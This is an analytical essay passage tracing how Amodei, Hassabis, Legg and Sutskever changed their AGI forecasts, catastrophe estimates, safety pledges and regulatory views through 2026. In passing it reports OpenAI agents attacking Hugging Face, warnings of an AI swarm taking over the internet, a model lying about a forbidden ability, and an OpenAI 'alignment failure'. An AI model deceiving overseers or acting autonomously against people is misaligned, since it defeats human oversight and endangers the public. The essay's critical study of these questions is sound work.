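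In February 2026 Amodei was still describing a "soft takeoff" with smooth, if steep, progress. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, and in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that took over the internet. His 2023 warning was about people misusing a model, whereas this one was about AI acting on its own. The period he gave ends in September 2027. If AI can't do this by then, he could reasonably say that a slowdown had prevented it.

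His probabilities of catastrophe have become harder to compare. In June 2026 he put the chance that AI would cause the collapse of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Huxiu. In September Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him for the odds that AI would kill everyone. Amodei said that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" but now found it more useful to separate the paths the world might take, as quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. In symbols:

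P(catastrophe) = P(right path) × P(catastrophe on the right path) + P(wrong path) × P(catastrophe on the wrong path)

Amodei is right that splitting the overall risk by path tells people more about what to do. With invented figures, if the danger is 2 per cent on the right path and 40 per cent on the wrong one, a 21 per cent chance of taking the wrong path gives an overall risk of about 10 per cent. But he supplied none of these three figures. He said only that the risk was very low on one path and could be higher than 10 per cent on the other, which is too vague for a later interviewer to hold him to. Anthropic went public two months after the interview, and a chief executive preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to avoid a headline number, though Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent was already on record.

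Cooper asked Amodei about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and written that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon said that executives soften their language for the press and that he heard the same people express fear in private. He didn't name Amodei. If he is right, the executives' public statements understate their fear, the opposite of what one would expect on the promotional reading. Amodei told Cooper that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The headline of International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* presented this as Amodei's fear that AI could threaten humanity "this decade", although the date came from Coxon.

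### Chips and laws

Of Amodei's views, his opposition to selling advanced chips to China has changed least. He argued that American export controls mattered even more after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, which some people took as evidence that the controls had failed. He said the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, so $1 billion would soon buy a much better model, and it mattered even more who could spend it. That September he said that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country".

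In his interview with Patel, Amodei added the political argument that conflict becomes more likely if two powers each believe their AI would probably win. He also feared that an authoritarian state with powerful AI would be very hard to dislodge. He expects some negotiation over the rules once AI gives one side a military advantage, and he wants democracies to negotiate from the stronger position. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but he has taken the same position with think tanks, podcast audiences and officials. Huxiu, which warned its readers about his hostility to China, noted that he kept to this position even though big technology companies had invested in Anthropic.

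Amodei's demands for regulation grew during 2026. In February he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because its supporters offered no federal law to replace them. He wanted to start with rules requiring companies to disclose risks. If the evidence of danger grew, perhaps later that year, he would support a law requiring filters against biological misuse. By June he wanted the government to require tests and audits before the most capable models were released. In September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. This was roughly the sequence he had said he would follow, and he had said in advance what evidence would change his position. Altman's demands for regulation had shrunk between 2023 and 2025.

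### The pledge to pause

At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, the moderator, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would describe Anthropic's mission as marketing. Amodei replied that the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months, before ChatGPT appeared, and had been the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous models. "So far, fingers crossed," he said, the company's commitments had held up pretty well.

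A version of Anthropic's main safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Patel's interview with Amodei had come out eleven days earlier. In its sixteen-minute chapter on making AI go well, Amodei discussed alignment research, filters, state laws and the approval of new drugs. Neither man mentioned the policy. Amodei almost certainly knew that the change was coming, since a company doesn't rewrite such a document in eleven days, but he may have felt unable to announce it early. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that the pressure to survive commercially while keeping the company's values was "just incredible", a remark that looks more informative now that the policy has changed.

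The Singju Post (2026) dates another long interview, with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, to the day the new policy took effect. According to its introduction, the interview includes a discussion of "the critical importance of safety".

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and said Anthropic would provide desks, badges and laptops whatever the others did. He also wanted the US government to consider exempting companies from competition law so that they could agree on safety standards, and democracies to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.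 In an interview that weekend he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

Giving up a promise to pause and then campaigning for a slowdown is consistent if a company that stops alone merely lets less careful rivals take the lead. Amodei told CNN much the same, that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge. But the February change removed the one commitment that could have made Anthropic stop regardless of what others did, and the September plan didn't restore it. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, but the slowdown itself depends on competitors and governments. Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote the day before the essay appeared that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in this way.

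In late November, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI systems that build their own successors. He said he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do this entirely on its own, but he didn't say where the limit should be. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic had told investors that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next".

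## Demis Hassabis's and Shane Legg's interviews

Hassabis often says that DeepMind is on schedule. He told Patel in February 2024 that the founders thought of the company as "a 20-year project" when they started it in 2010. He joked that such projects usually stay 20 years away forever, but said this one was on track. That schedule ends in 2030, a year he has named in many interviews since. Legg published his date of 2028 on his blog before the company existed.

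Legg's forecast has been steady. Hassabis kept his at roughly 2030 until early 2026, then moved it forward by one to four years, depending on which of his earlier figures is the baseline.

| Occasion | Wording | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of DeepMind, 2010, as he recalled it in 2024 | "a 20-year project" | 2030 |
| Patel, February 2024 | "within the next decade" | 2034 at the latest |
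| Panel in Paris, 2025, as the moderator recalled it | 50% by the end of the decade | 2030 |
| Fridman, July 2025 | 50% in five years, "so by 2030 let's say" | 2030 |
| Axios, December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Davos, January 2026 | "five to 10 years away" | 2031 to 2036 |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | five to eight years (from a Russian report) | 2031 to 2034 |
| Interview, April 2026 | very likely within five years (from a Chinese report) | 2031 at the latest |
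| Axios, May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| Stanford, mid-2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| Interview with Wendy Hall, after August 2026 | about 50% by 2030 | 2030 |
| Wall Street Journal Magazine, October 2026 | two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The year 2030 turns up in most of these rows, which makes the record look steadier than it is. At Davos it fell just before his range began. By the middle of 2026 it was the centre of the range, and in October it lay beyond the end. The midpoint of his range was seven and a half years in January and two and a half in October, so over those nine months the implied date moved by:

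0.75 + (2.5 − 7.5) = −4.25 years

That probably overstates the change. He also said at Davos that he was "still on the same kind of timeline" as his earlier forecast of even odds by 2030, and compared with that forecast he moved by only a year or two. The two Davos figures are somewhat inconsistent, because "five to ten years" puts nearly all the probability after 2030.

Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) says the path of Hassabis's earlier forecasts is disputed. Some of the figures are certainly second-hand. The New Delhi figure comes from a post on MirTesen, a Russian media platform, and the April figure comes from an article in The Paper, a Chinese outlet. The Stanford wording is better supported, because Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes it directly and he used almost the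 same words to Fast Company Middle East. According to The AI Corner, the interview with Hall, a British computer scientist, took place after he had stopped running the lab, so he was still giving 2030 even odds shortly before the October profile.

Hassabis had changed his view of agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, but he hadn't made his test easier. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), an interview from May, his shorter forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he expected agents to be far more useful within a year. In October he was still using his Einstein test, with the cut-off at 1901, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

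The abilities Hassabis thought were missing had changed much less. In 2024 he told Patel that models still needed planning, search and episodic memory, which lets a person recall a particular conversation long afterwards. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Memory was on both lists and was still unsolved, but he had become more confident that researchers would solve these problems soon.

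Tom's Guide also reports that Hassabis admitted using some urgent language on purpose, to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. His tone did change. In January he called talk of the singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). A few months later, at Stanford, he said that people might look back and realise they had been in its "foothills". His urgent tone doesn't prove that he also skewed his predicted dates, so a historian should give those dates more weight than the language around them.

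Hassabis's account of the 20-year plan is a recollection. He told the story to Patel fourteen years after the founding, when 2030 already looked plausible, and repeated it in nearly the same form on Google DeepMind's own podcast. A business plan or interview from 2010 that mentioned 20 years would be much better evidence. Legg's blog gives the story some support, since it shows that one founder expected AGI in the late 2020s just before the company started.

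### A forecast older than the company

In December 2009 Legg was a researcher in London, studying what neuroscience could teach AI designers, and had no AI company to promote. In his annual blog review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In his new, more exact estimate, the most likely year was still about 2025, but the expected value was 2028, and he gave a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. A reader sent a copy of the post to a mailing list within about a day, so the evidence for its date doesn't depend on Legg's own archive.

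This makes the forecast a rare control, because DeepMind had no investors to pitch to. Legg doesn't seem to have wanted it to be true, either. When a commenter, Carl Shulman, told him that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed with his dates, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." The control isn't perfect, though, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely than others to start a company to build it. Legg's forecast may have helped create DeepMind, in which case the founders' early optimism is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed.

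Legg gave two different years because his distribution was lopsided. The mode is the most likely single year, the median is the year by which the odds are even, and the mean, or expected value, is the probability-weighted average of all the possible years. AGI couldn't arrive before 2009, but it could take decades longer than he expected, and those late possibilities raise the mean. Legg explained that the probability he gave to the 2030s had raised his expected value to 2028 without making him more pessimistic.

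At the end of 2011 he repeated the forecast, and this time he named the curve, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. He gave no median, but anyone can work it out. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, then:

mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mode is 15 years after the start of 2010, and the mean is 18 years after. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(3σ²/2) = 1.2, so σ² is about 0.12. The median is then 15 × e^0.12, or about 17 years, which puts it in 2027. As a check, the narrowest span containing 90 per cent of the probability runs from 2018 to about 2037, very close to the range he gave in 2009.

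He wasn't completely consistent even then. In a written interview in 2011 he gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, provided that no disaster intervened. The log-normal curve implies about 99 per cent by 2050. The central date was nearly the same in both forecasts, but he was much less sure in the interview that human-level AI would arrive by 2050.

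Shulman mainly objected to the narrow range. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge made very different predictions, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent confident. Legg answered that hardly anyone followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that the few he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted that they were probably a biased sample. His answer was weak, even though his date now looks reasonable.

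In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, from October 2023, Patel read Legg his 2011 forecast and asked how he had arrived at it so early. Legg traced it to reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001, though his blog post implies 1999. He concluded from it that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Each would make the other more valuable and increase the reward for finding algorithms that could use them. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually unlock AGI. He now put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent, and joked that in 2029 somebody would tell him he had been wrong, although he had only said 50 per cent.

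Some months later Patel told Hassabis that Legg's "modal outcome" was 2028, then corrected himself and said it was perhaps the median. The correction was right, because Legg's mode had been 2025.

Legg has kept to 50 per cent by 2028 ever since, which has made his forecast bolder over time. Each year without AGI rules out some of the early possibilities, so someone who kept the 2009 curve would have to lower the odds of AGI arriving by any fixed date. The middle column shows what the reconstructed curve implies, given that AGI had not arrived by the date of each interview.

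| Date | Chance by the end of 2028 on the old curve | What Legg said |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 49% | 50% |
| December 2025 | 34% | 50% |
| September 2026 | 28% | 50% |

In 2023, Legg gave almost exactly the odds that his old forecast implied. By 2026 he was nearly twice as confident as that forecast implied, presumably because of the models' progress. The exact percentages depend on the reconstruction, and his 2009 phrase "roughly human level" may not mean quite the same as "minimal AGI", but neither affects the direction of the change.

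Legg's December 2025 restatement comes from an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Legg's definition of full AGI, like Hassabis's definition of AGI, includes producing new scientific theories, and Hassabis now expects AGI by 2029. Hassabis sounded more cautious than Legg for years, but on comparable definitions he now has the earlier date.

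### The argument at Davos

When Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage in January 2026, Beddoes began by asking whether each still stood by his forecast. Amodei had predicted 2026 or 2027 and said he didn't think that would be far off. Later he spoke of one to two years, "maybe a little longer". Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years was at least three years longer than Amodei's one to two.

Both men explained the gap with the same process, which they called closing the loop. Models that write code and do AI research help build the next models, which do that work better. Amodei said some of his engineers no longer wrote code themselves, and that within six to twelve months a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work. He conceded that AI couldn't speed up the whole loop, because making chips and training models take time. He still found it very hard to see how closing the loop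 could take more than a few years.

Hassabis agreed about code and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check an answer. He thought the natural sciences would be slower, because a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. His definition of AGI also includes robotics, and physical machines can't improve as fast as software. He thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients", and that some fields might need AGI itself to close the self-improvement loop. If self-improvement alone wasn't enough, researchers would also need to solve continual learning and world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings behave and can predict the results of an action.

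Hassabis and Amodei disagree both about how fast the loop on coding will close and about how much of science consists of engineering and mathematics. Amodei said that their difference came down to the first question, but Hassabis could watch AI automate all of programming and still say that the hardest part of science remained. Hassabis raised the second question himself and called it a theoretical one. A later breakthrough in coding would support Amodei's forecast without refuting Hassabis's reasons for doubt.

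By October the gap had almost closed, mostly because Hassabis had shortened his timeline. The news about agents may have persuaded him, since Amodei had said that code would be the key driver. But Hassabis had also spent the year among people with shorter timelines, and the interviews alone aren't enough to separate the two influences.

### Extinction, standards and a slower pace

Legg was worried about AGI before he co-founded DeepMind to build it. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide, which set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In the written interview of 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought technology would probably play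 a part in human extinction eventually. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also feared that once large companies and governments took the subject seriously, they might panic in secret and start an arms race.

In 2023 Legg sounded calmer and expected mostly good things from the next few years. He told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, so its makers had to give it good values from the start. He thought the system should reason through a difficult choice as a careful person does. It would list its options, predict the result of each, compare those results with ethical principles that society had chosen, and then act. People would check the reasoning as well as the answer.

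Patel objected that a model might understand ethics perfectly and still not care about it. Since it would also have read Mao, he asked how anyone could be sure which principles it followed. Legg said that people would have to specify the principles and then keep checking that the system followed them. That describes the goal rather than a method, as he partly admitted when he called teaching the values in the first place "the challenge". He was more forthcoming about his company's record. DeepMind's first safety hire, around 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared for his career. Legg also accepted that DeepMind had sped up AI capabilities, though he thought much of the progress would have happened soon anyway.

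Hassabis has usually talked about institutions. In 2024 he told Patel that AGI was much bigger than any one company or even the industry, and he wanted international agreement on how to use it, ideally at the level of the United Nations. On Google DeepMind's podcast he recommended a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European governments run together, for the last few years of work on AGI. He also told Patel that if a model showed an ability its makers had told it not to use, and then lied about it, he would ideally pause training until they understood why. He hoped any such behavior would emerge in a sealed test environment, secured to keep the AI in and hackers out.

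Hassabis's remarks on self-improvement are harder to reconcile. In July 2025 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wasn't sure a self-improving program was desirable, because it might lead to a "hard", or very sudden, takeoff. At Davos six months later he mentioned "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on", and again said it carried risks. He may have been thinking of slower versions with people in charge, like the DeepMind systems he had described to Fridman, but he was now including himself among those pursuing a goal he had doubted.

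At Davos, Hassabis also said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even his own timelines implied, so that society could get AGI right. He thought the technical dangers were "very tractable" if researchers had the time, but much harder to manage if competing projects raced. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timelines to his own. When Beddoes pointed out that Amodei could slow down, he answered that rivals abroad wouldn't, but that if the United States stopped selling them chips, only he and Hassabis would need to agree, and they could surely work it out. Hassabis said a slower pace would require coordination, and asked for minimum international safety standards for releasing models.

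Google wasn't slowing down at the time. In the same conversation, Hassabis said with some pride that his lab was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly" into Google's products. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, which describes the model's safety tests, until weeks later. Google, like Anthropic, had a reason not to slow down alone, but it could have published the safety tests on release day without an agreement with China.

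In September 2026 Amodei publicly asked for much the same thing Hassabis had wished for in January. Hassabis's reported comments over the following weeks were mostly about rules and standards. According to Free Press Journal, he warned at a Dublin summit in October that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. In the Wall Street Journal profile he said "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and that lawmakers who acted before people understood the technology would almost certainly get it wrong.

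These positions are compatible if experts and the industry set the standards, rather than legislators. But his own forecast makes waiting risky. A country that takes two years to write a law would have to begin now to have one in force by 2028, and he gave no sign that he expected people to understand AGI well enough before then. The case for waiting was stronger in January, when he thought there were five to ten years left.

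### Why the dates held for so long

Legg has been consistent largely because his early reasoning set out a series of causes that he could check over time, and the first ones occurred as he expected. Computing power and data kept growing, and in the 2020s companies trained models on far more text than anyone could read. He was less accurate about details. In his 2009 post, he predicted a supercomputer capable of 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, but no machine reached that speed on the standard test until 2022. The algorithms he expected to do the job of the brain's cortex, such as deep belief networks and liquid computation, mostly weren't the ones that worked. His date for AGI depends on the last step in his reasoning, which was always a guess: that AGI would follow a few years after models were trained on a lifetime's data.

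The consistency of Hassabis's forecasts up to 2025 is due more to their vagueness. Saying "I wouldn't be surprised" by AGI within a decade is compatible with almost any date, and a forecaster who gives a range of five to ten years can take in a good deal of new evidence without having to change it. The founding story probably helped too. Hassabis has often told people that his company is on track for 2030, so he has a ready answer when a host asks for a number, and a small reason not to give a different one.

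Google's money would also have made it easier for Hassabis to give cautious dates. He hasn't had to persuade venture capitalists to fund DeepMind since Google bought it, whereas Beddoes asked Amodei whether independent labs could last until enough revenue came in. Stellar Moments' account of a CNBC interview from January 2026 presents Google's finances as a possibly decisive advantage in a race that could bankrupt its rivals. Hassabis still faced commercial pressure, however. He told Fortune that commercial success was vital if the company was to keep offering the public resources such as AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, for free. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, partly from outside investors.

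Google's wealth doesn't explain why Hassabis's forecast moved in 2026, because the company had plenty of money all year. Isomorphic's fundraising is also a poor explanation, because the forecast was already shortening in April and investors in new medicines can profit whether or not AGI arrives in 2029.

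## Ilya Sutskever's interviews

Sutskever has given only a few long interviews, whereas Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have talked so often that a reader can follow their forecasts almost from month to month. Nearly three years passed between his conversation with Fridman in May 2020 and his first with Patel on 27 March 2023 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, 2023). He returned to Patel's show two years and eight months later. He also spoke at a Stanford seminar in April 2023, where, according to Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), he explained how he made complex decisions at OpenAI and predicted the future of deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

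The interviews with Fridman and Patel cover the same four subjects, so they are the easiest to compare.

| Subject | Fridman, May 2020 | Patel, March 2023 | Patel, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far current methods will go | AGI needs deep learning "plus maybe another small idea" | "really, really far", but probably not to AGI's final form | "some distance and then peter out" |
| When AGI or a human-like learner arrives | No date | Declines to give a number | 5 to 20 years |
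| What alignment requires | A drive to help people, learned from human judgments | Several methods at once | AI that cares about sentient life, and a cap on its power |
| How to release AI | In stages | With more confidence the more capable it is | Gradually, and earlier than he used to think |

### How far scaling will go

Sutskever didn't tell either host that scaling alone would lead to AGI. In 2020 he told Lex Fridman that AGI would take deep learning and some further ideas, and that he expected one of them to be self-play, in which copies of a system practice by competing with one another. (By 2025 he thought the old form of self-play was too narrow, because it mostly teaches skills such as negotiation and strategy.) In 2023 he warned Patel not to underestimate the existing approach, but thought it "quite likely" that AGI would take a somewhat different form. He also said that companies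 would run out of training data one day, though plenty was left.

Sutskever has changed his mind more about what AI models lack. In the 2023 Patel interview he compared language models to a self-driving Tesla, which seems to do everything but still isn't reliable. If AI had added little to the economy by 2030, which he thought unlikely, he would blame reliability, because people would still have to check every answer. That sounds like an engineering problem, which a company can solve by continuing to improve its product. By 2025 he thought the problem was more basic. He said that models generalise far worse than people do, meaning they carry less over from what they have practised to what they haven't, and that nobody yet knew how to build a system that generalises reliably.

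The two complaints may be about the same weakness. In 2020 he had told Fridman he would be impressed by a system that did some pedestrian task, such as translation, without ever making a mistake a person wouldn't.

In the 2023 interview, Sutskever said that coming up with new ideas was a modest part of his work and that understanding results took more of it. The chapter heading, "New ideas are overrated", exaggerates this and so seems to contradict his later complaint that AI has more companies than ideas.

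### The 2025 argument

Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and hoped for interesting results. GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls as the model grows, then gave companies a recipe. They followed it from 2020 to 2025, which he calls the age of scaling. He said the dates were approximate.

The famous results of the first period needed little compute. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper whose experiments each used at most 64 graphics processors, which Sutskever thought might equal two processors from 2025. He concluded that a research company needs a fair amount of compute but not the most in the world. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more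 and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

This argument suits a small company like Safe Superintelligence, but Sutskever didn't invent it for the company's investors. He told Fridman much the same in 2020, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI, which was then building GPT-3. He said that many breakthroughs wouldn't need huge amounts of compute, although building useful systems would.

As the supply of text runs low, companies have turned to reinforcement learning, and Sutskever doubts that they use it productively. A model may take thousands of steps before it offers a solution, and training then applies the grade for that solution to every step, so on a long task the model learns nothing until the end. A value function would help by estimating how well the task is going along the way, much as a chess player can tell that losing a piece is bad without playing to the end. He suspects that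 emotions do something similar for people, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. But he thinks a value function only speeds up learning, and that a model could learn the same things without one.

His evidence for a deeper problem is that models do very well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because companies gather every past contest problem and generate variations on them. He thinks the companies may do this unintentionally. Their teams have to choose which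 tasks to train on, and they take ideas from the tests because they want good scores on release day.

The analogy illustrates poor generalisation, but it doesn't prove that models have this problem. Patel suggested that pre-training might amount to 10,000 hours of free practice in every subject. Sutskever replied that the method's strength was its vast quantity of natural data, and that it was very hard to work out how a model relies on that data. His reply leaves open how much of a model's ability comes from practice and how much from understanding.

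People might also learn from few examples only because they inherit much of what they need from evolution. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But his ancestors had no use for programming, and people still learn it from far less data than models need, so he infers that people may have "better machine learning, period". Amodei guesses that this gap doesn't matter, in which case companies can get round it with more training. If Sutskever is right, they need a different way of learning. Copying the human one could take a lot of computing power, because neurons, he admits, may do more computing than people think.

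Sutskever said that current methods would "peter out", but he expected the companies' models to keep improving and to become much alike. He wasn't forecasting that the companies would go bankrupt. He thought they could still earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits, because each would have to work hard to stand out.

### Five to twenty years

Patel asked Sutskever to forecast when a system would learn as well as a human, and Sutskever said, "I think like 5 to 20." Patel asked whether he meant years, and Sutskever said "Mhm". The range implies a date between 2030 and 2045. Sutskever attached no probability to it, and Patel didn't ask for one.

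Even the middle of the range is uncertain. In 2023, when Patel asked about AI's share of the economy in 2030, Sutskever said that his error bars were on a logarithmic scale, so he was thinking in multiples rather than equal steps. If he thinks about arrival dates in the same way, the middle of his range is:

√(5 × 20) = 10 years

That would be 2035. The ordinary midpoint, 12.5 years, would be 2038.

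In 2023 he wouldn't give a number, partly because optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He said he expected a "good multi-year" period in which AI was valuable but not yet AGI, which is too vague to show whether his timeline lengthened between the two interviews. Even a date from 2023 might not have helped much, because he was using "AGI" differently. He told Patel then that the average college undergraduate was an AGI, but said in 2025 that a human being wasn't one.

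In the 2023 interview, Sutskever said that in about 2016 or 2017 he had made bets with people that deep learning would go really far. He admitted that he may have believed these aggressive predictions "only 50% on the inside". The predictions turned out well, but a historian who knew only about the bets would overestimate his confidence, even though he doesn't seem to have used them to raise money.

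### What alignment requires

In 2020, Sutskever told Fridman that people could definitely build AI systems that would want humans to control them, and compared this to parents wanting to help their children. As one possible method, he suggested training a separate system to recognise how people judge different situations, then using it as the value function of a more capable system. In his ideal world, people would act like the board of a company, with an AGI as the chief executive. They would vote on what the AGI should do, it would carry out their decision, and they could always fire it.

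By 2023 he was more cautious. He thought there were good ideas for aligning existing models, but warned against underestimating the difficulty of aligning models that were smarter than people and could misrepresent their intentions. He thought developers would need to test a model's behaviour under pressure and examine how it worked inside. The method that finally succeeded, he thought, might use a small, well-understood neural network to study a large one.

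In 2025 he proposed that the whole industry aim to build AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too, and people seem to empathize with animals using the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves. He took the AI's sentience for granted, though in 2020 he had argued to Fridman that if artificial networks can be similar enough to brains, some of them should be conscious, because people are. Patel objected that trillions of AIs would soon outnumber humans, so an AI that cared about all sentient beings might not leave humans in charge. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion. He also wanted a cap on the power of the strongest systems but wasn't sure how to impose one.

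By 2025 Sutskever had also become less comfortable with his picture of the AI chief executive. He described a person whose AI earns money, argues for the person's interests in politics and sends back a short report. The person says "keep it up" but is "no longer a participant", which he called precarious. In 2020 he had found a similar arrangement appealing. His alternative in 2025 was for people to become part AI through brain implants. He said he didn't like that solution, though in 2023 he had called the idea of becoming part AI "very tempting".

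Sutskever suggested that models' grasp of human values might be fragile for the same reason that they do badly at unfamiliar work, which is that they generalise unreliably. If so, his company's research would help with both alignment and unfamiliar work, but he said that nobody could tell yet whether this was right.

### The straight shot

Safe Superintelligence started in June 2024 with one goal, one product and one roadmap, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). It planned to develop capability and safety together without chasing product updates or benchmark rankings, an approach it called a way to "scale in peace". In November 2025 its founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Patel that the age of scaling was over.

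Patel asked whether the company still planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with no weaker products on the way. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still liked the idea of avoiding the "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. He was wavering because timelines might be long and because people need to see powerful AI. Reading an essay about what AI will do, he said, is nothing like watching an AI do it. Later he raised the subject again himself, saying that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect the company's plans.

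For Sutskever this was partly a return to an earlier view. In 2020 he defended OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version, because the full model might have made disinformation cheaper to produce. The 2024 plan departed from that view. He told Patel that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

Patel made much the same case for early release as Altman had, pointing out that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them and fixed the failures. Sutskever's own argument was that even most people who work on AI can't imagine a far more powerful system, so somebody has to show them one. A company could do that with a public demonstration, without selling anything.

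In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor in Sutskever's company, said it would launch its first language model by early the following week, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Sutskever said nothing, and the company hadn't confirmed outsiders' claims that the model could keep learning after its training, though this would fit what he had told Patel about learning on the job. Omni's *Nvidia satsar 50 miljarder på AI-startup med ny teknik* described his team's work as something beyond language models, so the press didn't agree on what kind of product it was.

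Globes also reported that investors were thought to be pressing him for progress. If they were, the release of a first model wouldn't show that he was acting on the reasons he gave Patel. By then the company had raised $7 billion, including about $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, and Globes expected it to spend that money on Nvidia's processors. The deal is consistent with his statement to Patel that more compute helps a company that wants to build the very best system, but it suggests that he no longer thought $3 billion was enough.

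### Predictions about his rivals

Most of what leaders say in these interviews is too vague to judge right or wrong, but Sutskever called two of his statements predictions. He said that as AI became more powerful, fierce competitors would start to collaborate on safety. He also said that once AI began to feel powerful to the people building it, all the AI companies would become "much more paranoid". He gave no date for either.

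The first prediction was the safer one, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken what Sutskever called a small step. He said he had first made the prediction in a talk about three years earlier, and in 2020 he had told Fridman that AI companies needed to build trust gradually because "we're all in it together". He was partly right. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made matching promises to admit outside evaluators, which counts as coordination, but neither company committed to joint safety work.

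The best evidence for the second prediction comes from OpenAI. In Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, Altman calls what happened over the summer a "legitimate AI safety accident and alignment failure". In the same article, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, says the company has to be willing to slow down when it isn't confident enough about safety. At the end of September, according to Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*, Altman told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes meant not starting to train a model at all. A few days later he took a less paranoid position, saying that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits of AI.

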